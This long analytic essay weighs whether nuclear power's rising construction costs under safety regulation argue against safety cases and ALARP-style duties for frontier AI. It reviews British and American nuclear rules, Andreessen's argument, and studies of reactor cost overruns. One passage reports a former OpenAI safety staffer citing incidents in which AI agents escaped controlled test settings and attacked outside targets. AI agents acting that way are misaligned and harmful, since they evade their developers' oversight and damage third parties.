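# Nuclear power's regulatory costs as a warning for AI safety rules

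## How nuclear safety is regulated, and why it enters the AI debate

Civil nuclear power often comes up in arguments about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence. It is a useful technology that can go badly wrong, and governments have regulated it closely for more than sixty years. People on both sides of the AI argument draw lessons from the result. Those lessons depend on some details of nuclear regulation that differ between Britain and the United States, where most of the examples come from.

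The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has regulated safety at Great Britain's nuclear sites since 2014. Its American counterpart, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes its work as issuing licences, carrying out inspections, making and enforcing regulations, and planning for incidents (NRC, 2026). The NRC's rules cover power stations as well as hospitals and universities that use radioactive materials.

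### The safety case and the licence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For a nuclear plant, it is usually a large set of documents headed by a summary report. Under *Safety cases*, a guide that the regulator ONR published for its inspectors in June 2026, the argument has to cover the plant's whole life, from early design to decommissioning.

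The dutyholder, the company or person legally responsible for the safety of the activity, writes the safety case. For a power station, this is the firm that holds the site licence. A dutyholder may hire consultants to draft the text but remains legally responsible. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) then judge whether the case is adequate.

Inspectors expect to be able to trace claims through arguments to evidence. One of ONR's example claims is that the fuel stays intact as a barrier to the release of radioactive products, both in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. An argument for that claim might be that the metal cladding around the fuel never gets hot enough to fail. The evidence would be temperature calculations, checks on the computer code behind them, laboratory tests and records from similar reactors.

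A smaller example shows the work involved more clearly. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, drafted a safety case for an imaginary robot that surveys a pond where spent reactor fuel lies under more than ten metres of water. They considered two ways to reduce the risk of the robot hitting the pond wall or something stored in the pond. The simpler was to surround the robot with "cat's whiskers", feelers that trip a switch on contact and cut power to the propellers. An engineer can estimate how often these will fail. The other was to let software steer the robot round obstacles. This would help the robot do its job better, but it makes the safety case much harder because somebody has to show how reliably the software behaves. Anderson and Dennis judged that the tools for showing this were not yet ready, and they rested no safety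 claim on the robot's machine-learning components.

The licence makes the safety case a legal requirement. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids anyone to operate a reactor without a licence, and ONR must attach whatever conditions it considers "necessary or desirable in the interests of safety". According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), ONR attaches the same 36 standard conditions to every licence. One requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for producing safety cases, and another requires it to produce an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety.

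Under ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the regulator can grant a company a licence once it is satisfied that the organisation is capable and the site suitable, well before the company has finished its safety case for construction. The company then needs permission to pass each of a series of hold points. These typically fall at the first structural concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety, at commissioning (when fuel may first arrive on site), and at the reactor's first self-sustaining chain reaction. At each one, the company submits the relevant safety case and cannot start that stage of the work until ONR finds the case adequate. Applicants pay for the time ONR spends on their licensing. Once the reactor is running, the licensee normally reviews the whole safety case at least every ten years.

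The hold points make sense because a flaw in a reactor building's foundations is very hard to fix later. They also mean that a disagreement over the safety case can stop a project after the company has begun to spend heavily.

A safety case can also fail to serve its purpose. ONR's guide for inspectors reprints findings from a 2009 review by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed 14 people. Staff could read the Nimrod's full safety case from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, and operators at the aircraft's base did not know that the original version existed. Haddon-Cave complained more generally of safety cases that were impenetrably long, were written in back offices by consultants who had never seen the aircraft, and aimed to show that the aircraft was safe rather than to find out how it might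 not be. Nuclear regulators recognise the problem. In ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), Colin Tait, a deputy director, said that the new guidance should help to restore the safety case as "a practical tool used by dutyholders to manage risk", which suggests that many cases had stopped being one.

### ALARP and ALARA

Two similar phrases run through the subject, and it is easy to mix them up.

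ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is the British duty to reduce risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. It rests on the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which binds employers generally, so it applies to bakeries as well as nuclear operators. The gross disproportion test is older than the Act. According to The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019), it comes from a court case in the late 1940s, Edwards v National Coal Board.

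The word "grossly" means that a company that wants to refuse a safety measure has to show that the cost far exceeds the benefit, not just slightly. But dutyholders usually meet the duty by following established good practice, as Anderson and Dennis explain, and compare costs and benefits only where no such practice fits.

ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", is the international radiation-protection principle for keeping doses down, and American rules have used it for about fifty years. Dose limits set the most radiation a worker or member of the public may receive, and under ALARA operators are expected to keep doses as far below those limits as is practical, as McDermott (2026) explains in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*.

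ALARP grew out of British employment law and covers any risk to people, including explosions and falls from ladders, while ALARA grew out of radiation science and covers radiation doses. ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which holds that the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose and that no dose is entirely safe, according to a summary in the American Institute of Physics (AIP) policy news. If that is right, every reduction in dose does some good, however small, and there is always a reason to ask for another. The NRC last made a major revision to its radiation rules in 1991, when it adopted the model as a working assumption and accepted most of the 1977 recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection.

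ALARA may not last much longer in American regulation. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the principle and the model. The Department of Energy removed ALARA from its own radiation rules in January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, without adopting a direct replacement. In July the NRC proposed keeping the main dose limits but replacing ALARA with a graded list of actions that become stricter as a worker's likely dose approaches the limit. The commission expected to finish the change within months.

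It objects that ALARA allows "excessive subjectivity", which leads to overcautious assessments and uneven enforcement. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant quoted in Fortune (2026), called the result a "moving target". In the same article, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the industry, cautioned that parts of the proposal could raise permissible doses in some cases, though still below the cap.

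Britain has made no similar move against ALARP. In February 2026 the government published nine principles to guide its use, and ONR's *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) still treats it as fundamental to nuclear safety. Arguments about "reasonably achievable" doses in America and "reasonably practicable" risk in Britain therefore concern different duties, and only the American duty is being phased out.

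### Three bands of risk

British regulators apply ALARP more strictly to some risks than to others. They sort risks into three bands, an approach the nuclear industry knows from a 1992 government report, *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*.

Risks in the top band are unacceptable. The regulator allows the activity only in exceptional circumstances, whatever its benefits. The lower edge of this band is the tolerability limit.

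Below that limit, a risk is tolerable if it is ALARP. People put up with it for the activity's benefits, provided the dutyholder has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. Operators and regulators argue mostly about risks in this middle band.

At the bottom, the risk is broadly acceptable, so low that regulators do not usually press for further reduction. In the draft of its new assessment principles, ONR (2026) says that inspectors should not seek more safety improvements once risk is below a certain level, even if further reduction is technically possible. ONR intends to publish the final text by the end of 2026 and plans to update the framework when it has the findings of a government panel on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

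The 61508 Association, an industry body for process safety, points out that a risk must already be tolerable before anyone can call it ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). An operator whose plant falls in the top risk band must therefore bring the risk below the upper limit before it can argue that further repairs would cost too much. Without that limit, the only test would be whether one more precaution was worth its cost.

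### Rules about equipment and duties to argue

A regulator can write safety rules in two broad ways. Prescriptive rules specify the equipment or procedure, such as two backup generators of a stated power in separate buildings. The operator installs them and an inspector counts them, so it is clear whether the operator has complied. Goal-setting rules specify the result and let the operator choose the means. The operator must then show, through a safety case, that the chosen means will work.

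British nuclear regulation mostly sets goals. ONR's *LC 14*, a guide to the licence condition on safety documents, describes most conditions as goal-setting and leaves the specifics to the dutyholder. Inspectors may not insist on a particular format for the safety case. American regulation has traditionally relied more on written requirements, which include ALARA as an open-ended duty.

Prescriptive rules are easier to check and plan around, but somebody has to know in advance what to prescribe, which is hard for a new design. An operator that has met every requirement may also stop looking for problems. Goal-setting leaves the people who know the plant best to work out how to make it safe. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, wanted safety cases to "encourage people to think as actively as they can to reduce risks". The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a panel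 that reviewed British nuclear regulation for the government in 2025, heard praise for the adaptability of the goal-based system in its interim work. However, an operator under this system cannot be sure how much argument will be enough until the regulator has accepted it.

In practice the two styles overlap, because guidance builds up around a broad goal until companies treat it as a rulebook. The same taskforce later asked for a review of regulatory guidance to restore what the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* calls a "genuinely non-prescriptive system". The NRC, meanwhile, wants to replace a duty that depends on judgement with fixed thresholds. Reformers in both countries want cheaper reactors, but the British are seeking more discretion and the Americans less. This is a reason to be cautious about blaming the cost of reactors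 on one style of rule.

### From reactors to AI models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nobody has a proven list of equipment that would make such a model safe, which is a reason to prefer goal-setting rules for it. Researchers have proposed that AI developers write safety cases for their models, a practice borrowed from the nuclear industry, which has a poor record on cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and described regulation as central to the country's relative decline in the field.

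Opponents of strict AI rules see nuclear power as a warning. They argue that safety duties with no clear end made a useful technology too expensive to build, and that strict rules would do the same to AI, depriving the public of its benefits. The main reply is that nuclear regulators work within agreed limits on how much risk is tolerable, while AI has no such limits.

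## The argument from nuclear power against strict AI rules, and the opposite use of the comparison

The argument from nuclear power appears mostly in essays, podcasts and interviews, and its proponents seldom spell out every step. Marc Andreessen has been making it since at least 2023. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in how governments regulate them.

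In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen named the precautionary principle as an enemy. The principle has several versions, but it is roughly the idea that people should hold back from an activity that might do serious harm until they have good evidence that it is safe. Andreessen wrote that its inventors meant it to stop the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power, and he called the result "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He gave no source for this account of its origin.

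Elsewhere in the manifesto, Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that allowing deaths that AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". He did not say outright that AI rules would repeat what happened to reactors, but readers can easily draw that conclusion from this passage and the one on reactors because he treats intelligence and energy as the two resources that progress most needs.

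In March 2024, Andreessen discussed both nuclear power and AI regulation in a public conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, which his firm, a16z, published as *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024). Andreessen recalled President Nixon's plan for 1,000 nuclear plants and added that the NRC, which Nixon also created, "guarantees that won't happen". He advised governments to regulate the uses of AI but not the technology itself, just as they don't regulate microchips or databases. Under this approach, a drug designed by AI would still need approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

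By 2026 he was putting it more strongly, describing the NRC on the podcast episode *Joe Rogan Experience #2501* as an agency that had made stopping nuclear plants its purpose. That is an exaggeration, since nuclear plants supply around a fifth of American electricity and many of them opened after the commission began work in 1975. But the country came nowhere near 1,000 plants. His views also carry more weight than they did in 2023. *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), an event notice from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies him as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

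Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, proposed an AI agency like the NRC, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has also proposed a commission. In June 2026 Blake Scholl, who founded the supersonic aircraft company Boom, answered Khanna with the warning about nuclear power. Khanna and Scholl were both referring to the NRC. People will probably want to copy it if they judge it by the accidents that American reactors have had, and to avoid anything like it if they judge it by the reactors that nobody built.

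A narrower version of the argument appeared in The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025), which warns against a single agency for all AI but accepts that particular uses need rules. Its cautionary examples are the Atomic Energy Commission and its successor, the NRC. The United States set up the commission in 1946 to supervise every use of atomic energy, military and civilian. The essay compares this to an imaginary Department of Electricity, founded in 1900, that has to write one code for houses, aeroplanes, telephones and toasters. Industrial countries instead came to regulate wiring through building codes and toasters through product safety rules. The essay also describes the opposite mistake, Congress's 1998 decision to protect online shops from some state and local taxes. The shops supposedly needed shelter, but Amazon would almost certainly have flourished without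 it.

Andreessen and the essay both argue for rules on how AI is used, but only the essay discusses what goes wrong when the rules are too light.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the nuclear warning runs like this:

1. The cost of building nuclear plants rose steeply.
2. Safety regulation caused much of the rise.
3. It did so because the rules had no stopping point, and because regulators bore no cost when the public lost a benefit.
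4. AI safety cases and ALARP-style duties would share that feature.
5. The benefits lost would outweigh the harm prevented.

If all five are true, governments should not impose such duties on AI developers.

The third premise describes a mechanism with two parts. First, if an inspector can always name one more precaution that would make a reactor slightly safer, and no rule sets a stopping point, the plant gets a little more expensive each time. Second, the inspector has little reason to agree that the last precaution was not worth the money. A regulator who approves a reactor that later melts down will take the blame, but one who delays a reactor that would have run safely for forty years will probably hear no complaint from the people who would have used its electricity, because they don't know the delay affected them.

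A regulator might face lopsided blame and still work under a rule with a stated end point. Britain's gross disproportion test is such a rule, at least on paper. One could therefore accept the first three premises about American reactors and reject the fourth for AI, provided the AI rules also had an end point. The argument has most force against open-ended duties and much less against rules that state where the duty ends.

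The argument is also weaker than it sounds, because it needs all five premises to be true. If each premise is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). Anyone who is very confident of the conclusion from nuclear history alone therefore has to be very confident of every premise. Strict AI rules could still be a bad idea for other reasons.

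### Which steps the speakers argue for

Andreessen barely uses the first premise. His manifesto does not mention the cost of a reactor. He complains that bad ideas "effectively outlawed fission" and says Americans could build Nixon's plants now, "anytime we decide we want to". That would be true only if politics were the whole obstacle. If wages, interest rates or poor project management had also made reactors expensive, a decision in Washington would not be enough. The Spectator Australia's essay likewise concentrates on a slowdown in licensing. Advocates of the nuclear warning tend not to distinguish between the damage an agency does by refusing to license reactors and the damage it does by demanding so much that licensed reactors become too expensive.

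The warning depends on some version of the second premise, but nobody quoted so far offers figures for it. The Spectator Australia's essay is the most careful. It attributes the claim to "many energy analysts" and lists other reasons nuclear power lost support: the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, the counterculture that followed the 1960s, fear of nuclear war, and popular misunderstandings about radiation.

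A rival account puts most of the blame on the industry. Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, recommended an essay that compares AI companies with the nuclear industry of a generation ago. The essay argues that the nuclear industry spent two decades talking over the public, and that the public didn't trust it when the accidents came. Companies cancelled more than a hundred planned American reactors after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear pioneer, had admitted in 1976 that public acceptance was a question "that we missed rather badly".

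On this account, AI companies should worry less about regulators and more about having a serious accident when the public already distrusts them. But the two accounts overlap, because an accident can frighten voters into wanting stricter rules, which raise costs. It is then hard to say whether the accident or the rules prevented the next reactor from being built. The distinction matters for AI because, if the accident was the real cause, rules that prevent accidents may protect the industry.

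The manifesto makes the third premise's claim about incentives. It complains of experts who are "unelected, and unaccountable" and who interfere in other people's lives with "total insulation from the consequences". The Trump administration has come closer to making the premise's claim about stopping points. It accused the NRC of trying to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks", a phrase quoted in The Spectator Australia's essay. ALARA comes closest among American duties to a rule with no stopping point.

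The fourth premise gets the least argument. Andreessen's manifesto lists "risk management" and "trust and safety" among the names of a campaign against technology, but it doesn't examine any actual or proposed AI rule. The premise could apply to Khanna's proposal, because an agency modelled on the NRC might well copy its habits. But Congress would write the new agency's statute and could require it to count lost benefits. Effective Altruism Forum contributors have also debated this premise.

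Andreessen argues for the fifth premise mainly by describing AI's benefits. He expects AI to help prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates, with the rest going to everyone else. If that holds for AI, the public would bear most of the loss from a delay, and companies like the ones his firm backs would bear very little. This is a serious objection to dismissing the nuclear warning as self-interest.

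However, this argument covers only half of the comparison. The harm from an AI accident could also fall mostly on people who do not own the company. The manifesto hardly weighs this harm, since it puts "existential risk" on the same list as "risk management". The Spectator Australia's essay states its assumption more openly. It rejects a moratorium on AI development and a single AI agency "unless we give credence to apocalyptic fears", which it regards as closer to science fiction than science. Readers who give those fears even a modest probability therefore reject a premise that the essay's argument depends on.

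The nuclear half of the fifth premise is also disputable. The economist Quiggin (2023) replied to the manifesto that solar power makes a much better case for technological optimism. He put new solar capacity at around 400 gigawatts a year, almost as much as the total capacity of all existing nuclear plants. This comparison overstates solar's relative output, because a gigawatt of solar panels produces less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of reactors. But the public loses less from an unbuilt reactor when the alternative is cheaper. Andreessen's argument is stronger for the decades before solar became cheap.

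*The techno optimists fallacy*, an essay in the newsletter Slow Boring, concedes that the NRC may be too burdensome and says governments should not regulate reactors so strictly that people end up using more dangerous energy sources. But it also says that nuclear waste needs careful storage and that the best amount of regulation is not zero. On this view, someone could accept the first three premises in full and conclude only that the rules should have been lighter.

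### Nuclear safety as a model for AI

Other people want AI companies to copy the nuclear industry. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, presented nuclear regulation as a model for AI in a 2023 article. David Robinson made a similar comparison in October 2026, when he left OpenAI and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic.

Robinson had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. In three and a half years at the company, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI handles severe risks, according to the AFP report in Japan Today, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He therefore knew how a leading AI company writes its safety documents, which Andreessen and Scholl had less opportunity to see.

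He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but he thought this method no longer suited systems as capable as the ones the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He pointed to incidents since the start of the summer in which AI agents had escaped from controlled settings and attacked outside targets. He argued that people will always make mistakes, and that the aviation and nuclear industries plan for this with several layers of safeguards, so that one mistake does not "open a door to disaster". AI companies don't know how to work this way, he wrote, but other people do.

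The news coverage made it unclear what Robinson was asking for. The headline of Chen (2026), *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, is about regulation, but the words Chen quotes, "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", describe how a company should prepare a model for release. A company could do all of that without a regulator. The nuclear warning is about what happens when a government agency can keep demanding more, so it doesn't directly apply to Robinson's advice.

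That leaves open whether companies would follow the advice unprompted. Constantin reports that OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Around the same time, the heads of the leading AI companies met at the White House and committed to internal controls and outside analysts as an alternative to government rules. Robinson's account is some evidence against relying on voluntary measures. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but still thought the company was failing to take enough care as it sprinted "from one launch to the next".

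His examples also count against Andreessen's preferred alternative, which is to regulate the uses of AI. Such rules apply when somebody uses a model for a particular task, such as designing a drug or driving a lorry. OpenAI's agents went out of control while the company was still testing them, so the drug regulator and other agencies that supervise particular uses would have had no reason to examine them.

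Robinson and Andreessen disagree most about trial and error. Andreessen admires it and praises "leaps into the unknown" in the manifesto. He has a good case for most technologies, because a failed product does limited damage and the next version improves on it. Robinson's case depends on some AI failures being too large to learn from afterwards. AFP summarises his fear as being that AI systems could soon escape human control and conceivably wipe out humanity. If he is right, the fifth premise fails almost regardless of the benefits. But the slow planning he recommends would delay useful products for little gain if he is badly wrong.

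He wrote that the AI industry has not even managed to define alignment, the training of AI systems to respect human values, which is a difficulty for his own side too. A nuclear operator can state what it has to show, such as that the fuel will stay intact, but an AI company that wanted to plan the same way would first have to decide what it was trying to prove.

### Reactors and weapons

Only a minority of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology involve power stations. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, observes that the comparison of AI to nuclear weapons appears to have prevailed over dozens of other analogies in government and the media. In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Others look to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for ideas about governing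 AI.

Gibbons finds the weapons comparison useful up to a point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a powerful model. But she also quotes two experts who see no equivalent in nuclear weapons to the public release of a tool that anyone can use and improve.

For the argument about regulatory costs, the difference between a bomb and a reactor matters more than any of this. A rule that leaves the world with fewer reactors may deprive households of clean electricity, whereas a treaty that leaves it with fewer warheads takes away nothing they wanted to buy. The fifth premise makes sense only for a technology with ordinary users who stand to lose something, so it doesn't apply to a proposal to treat AI as a weapon. The price of a power station doesn't refute the case for keeping dangerous models away from terrorists.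 Nor does the horror of nuclear war show how many precautions a reactor operator should pay for.

Some proposals combine the two. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an international body like the IAEA, which promotes the safe civil use of nuclear technology and checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Anyone applying the warning from nuclear power to such a body would first need to know which of those jobs it would do.

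### What an analogy can do when the fields differ

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She sorts them into four groups: the early years of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Reactors are central only to the last group, which also covers aviation, medicines and finance.

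The works in that group treat nuclear regulation as something to build on. They recommend that developers show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level, that a single outside body supervise them, that the regulator have deep technical knowledge of its own, and that companies report accidents and near misses. Hatz calls the group "quite optimistic", and her account of it mentions no warning about cost. That absence may partly reflect how she searched. Her example search terms include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", which would find papers on treaties more readily than papers on construction budgets, and she kept only works that made recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks. Even so, the researchers who recommend nuclear-style rules and the investors who warn against them seem mostly not to have addressed each other's arguments.

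Hatz also describes how governments have often limited what a nuclear operator must pay after an accident, and have required insurance or offered public money to cover the rest. These arrangements shield the industry from part of the cost of its accidents. The warning drawn from nuclear power leaves them out, but a fair account of how the state treated the industry would have to include them as well as the delays.

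Critics often reject comparisons between AI and nuclear technology because AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and it has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two fields are not closely alike. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a new situation precisely. It can make bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took equally bold ones seriously. It can also help people avoid policies that failed, or that worked in one field but would fail in another.

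The nuclear warning is a lesson of this cautionary kind. It is harder to dismiss than it first appears because it requires AI and reactors to share only the mechanism in the third premise, so other technical differences between them don't refute it. A good answer would show that AI regulators would know when to stop, or that they would have to account for the benefits they prevented. Khanna's proposal depends on a closer similarity. Copying an institution requires some assurance that its methods would work on the new subject, so the differences between software and reactors matter a lot.

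Hatz cites two cautions about reasoning from history. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early plans for international control of the atom, point out that they had only a single case. The warning from nuclear power also depends on a counterfactual, which is what reactors would have cost and how often they would have failed under lighter rules. But it can be checked against more cases than a lesson from the Manhattan Project, which happened once. Several countries have built reactors, in different decades and under different regulators, and their costs can be compared.

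## How much of nuclear power's cost rise came from regulation

In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the widest comparison of reactor costs across countries. It covered 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 per cent of all the reactors ever built. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power. According to the institute's summary of the paper, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, earlier studies had covered less than a third of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010, almost all of them American or French.

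The three researchers compared overnight costs. An overnight cost is what a plant would cost if the builder could finish it in a single night, so it includes labour, materials and engineering but not interest on loans. The table gives these costs per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 US dollars. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, took the American, South Korean and Japanese figures from the 2016 data. The French figure is a rough average, calculated by dividing two published totals for the fleet by its capacity of about 63 gigawatts.

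| Country | Overnight cost per kilowatt | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 in the 1960s; up to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after 1979 | 40–60 months for plants finished in the 1960s; often 150–200 by the late 1970s |
| France | Roughly $1,500–1,800 on average | 65–90 months for the main 900-megawatt series |
| South Korea | About $3,500 for the first reactor, begun in 1972; $1,690 for two begun in 1997; $1,762–2,061 for the latest, begun 2008–2013 | 50–58 months before the latest design; 72–79 months for that design |
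| Japan | $1,300–2,400 for most reactors begun in the 1970s; $2,200–5,700 from the 1980s to 2004 | About 48 months on average |

The American rise was by far the steepest, but its size depends on which plants are compared. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, puts the cost of reactors begun in the late 1970s at nine times that of reactors begun in the 1960s. Lovering and her colleagues found that the median cost of reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 was 2.8 times higher than that of reactors already finished. Costs also varied widely within the unfinished group. St Lucie-2 in Florida, for example, took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt.

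In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus wrote that the evidence for dramatic cost escalation came entirely from the United States. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) rejected this reading of the data in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. Two of them had written the earlier American study that "Historical construction costs" was meant to correct.

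Their main objection was to the use of overnight costs, which exclude financing. Reactors take years to build even when all goes well, and the owner pays interest throughout. The two newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, cost about $10,800 per kilowatt overnight in 2023 dollars. Pielke reports in the second part of *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that financing raises the figure to about $15,700. Overnight costs therefore understate how much costs rose wherever construction slowed down.

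Koomey and his co-authors also questioned the data on France and South Korea, the two countries that look best. The French figures came from the national audit court, which had left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Including these raises the overnight total from €73 billion to €83 billion. The court had also published costs only for pairs of reactors, which hides some of the variation between them. The South Korean figures came from the state utility that builds the reactors, and no outsider had audited them. The critics also pointed out that the paper's own graphs showed costs rising from the 1970s in Canada, West Germany and India. The Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet* describes costs in those three countries, and in France and Japan, as "fairly stable".

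The critics are probably right that costs rose almost everywhere. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, also found that costs in seven countries generally stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s, before Three Mile Island. But an extra €10 billion adds only about 14 per cent to the French bill, which leaves France far below the American figures. The first premise of the nuclear warning, that reactor construction costs rose steeply, is therefore true of the United States and, in a milder form, of most other countries. South Korea is the exception, if its utility's figures are reliable.

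### Where the extra money went in the United States

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of the American rise. The researchers started with the overnight costs of 107 American plants. Engineers usually expect a product to get cheaper as companies make more of it, but the cost of these plants more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four most widely built reactor designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

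To find out why, the researchers used a Department of Energy database that recorded what it cost to build one type of plant, with a Westinghouse reactor, in different years. The database splits the cost into 61 accounts. They divided each account's cost increase between 1976 and 1987 by the increase for the whole plant.

Indirect costs made up 72 per cent of the rise. These are the costs of running a construction project, rather than of the concrete, pipes and machinery and the labour to install them. The items that grew most were head-office engineering, site supervisors, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes, while the reactor design stayed the same.

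People who blame regulation often cite the 72 per cent, and the database's own reports give them some support. Its compilers attributed most of the increase to "activities and practices related to meeting accountability type requirements", as quoted in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). That category includes regulatory reviews, but also project control and design checks, which any large project needs. Spending on supervisors also rises when a site is badly run and the work takes longer. The 72 per cent therefore shows what kind of spending grew, but it is much weaker evidence of who caused the growth.

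Eash-Gates and colleagues went further with one part of the plant, the containment building. This is the airtight shell of steel and concrete that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. They chose it because it has a simple shape, published drawings and strict safety requirements. Their model works out the direct cost of each material in the structure like this:

cost per watt = (volume of material ÷ plant output) × (price per cubic metre + hourly wage ÷ cubic metres installed per hour)

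The last term matters most for the early period. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of concrete a worker installed per hour fell by about half, so the labour cost per cubic metre doubled even at the same wage. The amount of steel installed per hour fell by about 40 per cent, which raised its labour cost by two thirds. The building's dimensions stayed the same.

Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, designed after 1987, relies on natural air flow for emergency cooling, which required separating the steel shell from the concrete around it and making the steel five times as thick. About 80 per cent of the building's cost increase between 1976 and 2017 came in this later period.

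The researchers then traced these changes to the human activities behind them. They attributed roughly 30 per cent of the increase over the four decades to research and development, such as the AP1000 redesign, and about another 30 per cent to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with work on site. Most of the rest came from a decline in workers' performance that no rule had directly required.

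The 30 per cent for safety is the closest thing to a measurement of regulation's share, but it covers only the direct costs of the containment building, which were 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. It also rests on a narrow definition of regulation's effect. Westinghouse redesigned its reactor partly to make it safer, and Eash-Gates and colleagues accept that some of the decline in performance may have been indirectly linked to safety rules. The true share for the containment building could therefore easily be above 30 per cent. Nobody has worked out whether the same is true of turbines or head-office engineering.

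Productivity across American construction fell by about 14 per cent in these years. At nuclear sites it fell five to six times as fast, with a sudden drop between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island. The timing suggests that regulation was a cause, since the NRC responded to the accident by demanding new documentation and putting its own inspectors on building sites. But interviews with workers on nuclear sites suggest that disorganisation slowed the work. They were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mostly because they were waiting for materials or tools, working in overcrowded areas, or held up by crews from other trades. Decades later, crews at Vogtle and at an abandoned project in South Carolina placed concrete at rates eight to thirteen times slower than those in the industry's cost guidelines.

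### Why the causes are hard to separate

Much of the difficulty comes from rules that changed during construction. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to figures Pielke takes from the energy analyst Charles Komanoff. Many of the new requirements applied to half-built plants, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. A 1971 court decision about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland led to revised rules that affected 88 reactors in permitting, construction or licensing.

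A requirement added late costs far more than it would have at the start, because the owner pays for the original work, its removal, the new work, and the time of every crew that has to wait. The cost also depends on the builder. A company that starts work before finishing its drawings will have more to redo when the rules change, though it would have had to redo some of that work anyway.

When causes multiply each other like this, there is no single correct way to divide the cost increase between them. Suppose new rules double the hours of work a reactor needs and poor management doubles the cost of each hour, so the labour bill rises from 100 to 400. If the rules had changed but management had stayed good, the bill would have been 200, so the rules seem to explain 100 of the extra 300, or a third. But if the rules had stayed the same and management had worsened, the bill would have been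 200 instead of 400, so the rules seem to explain two thirds. Eash-Gates and colleagues compare causes on a logarithmic scale, which would assign half to each in this example. This is a reasonable convention, but a different one would give a different answer from the same facts.

Interest causes the same trouble. Forsyth and colleagues use a simple formula for it:

interest = ½ × overnight cost × years of construction × interest rate

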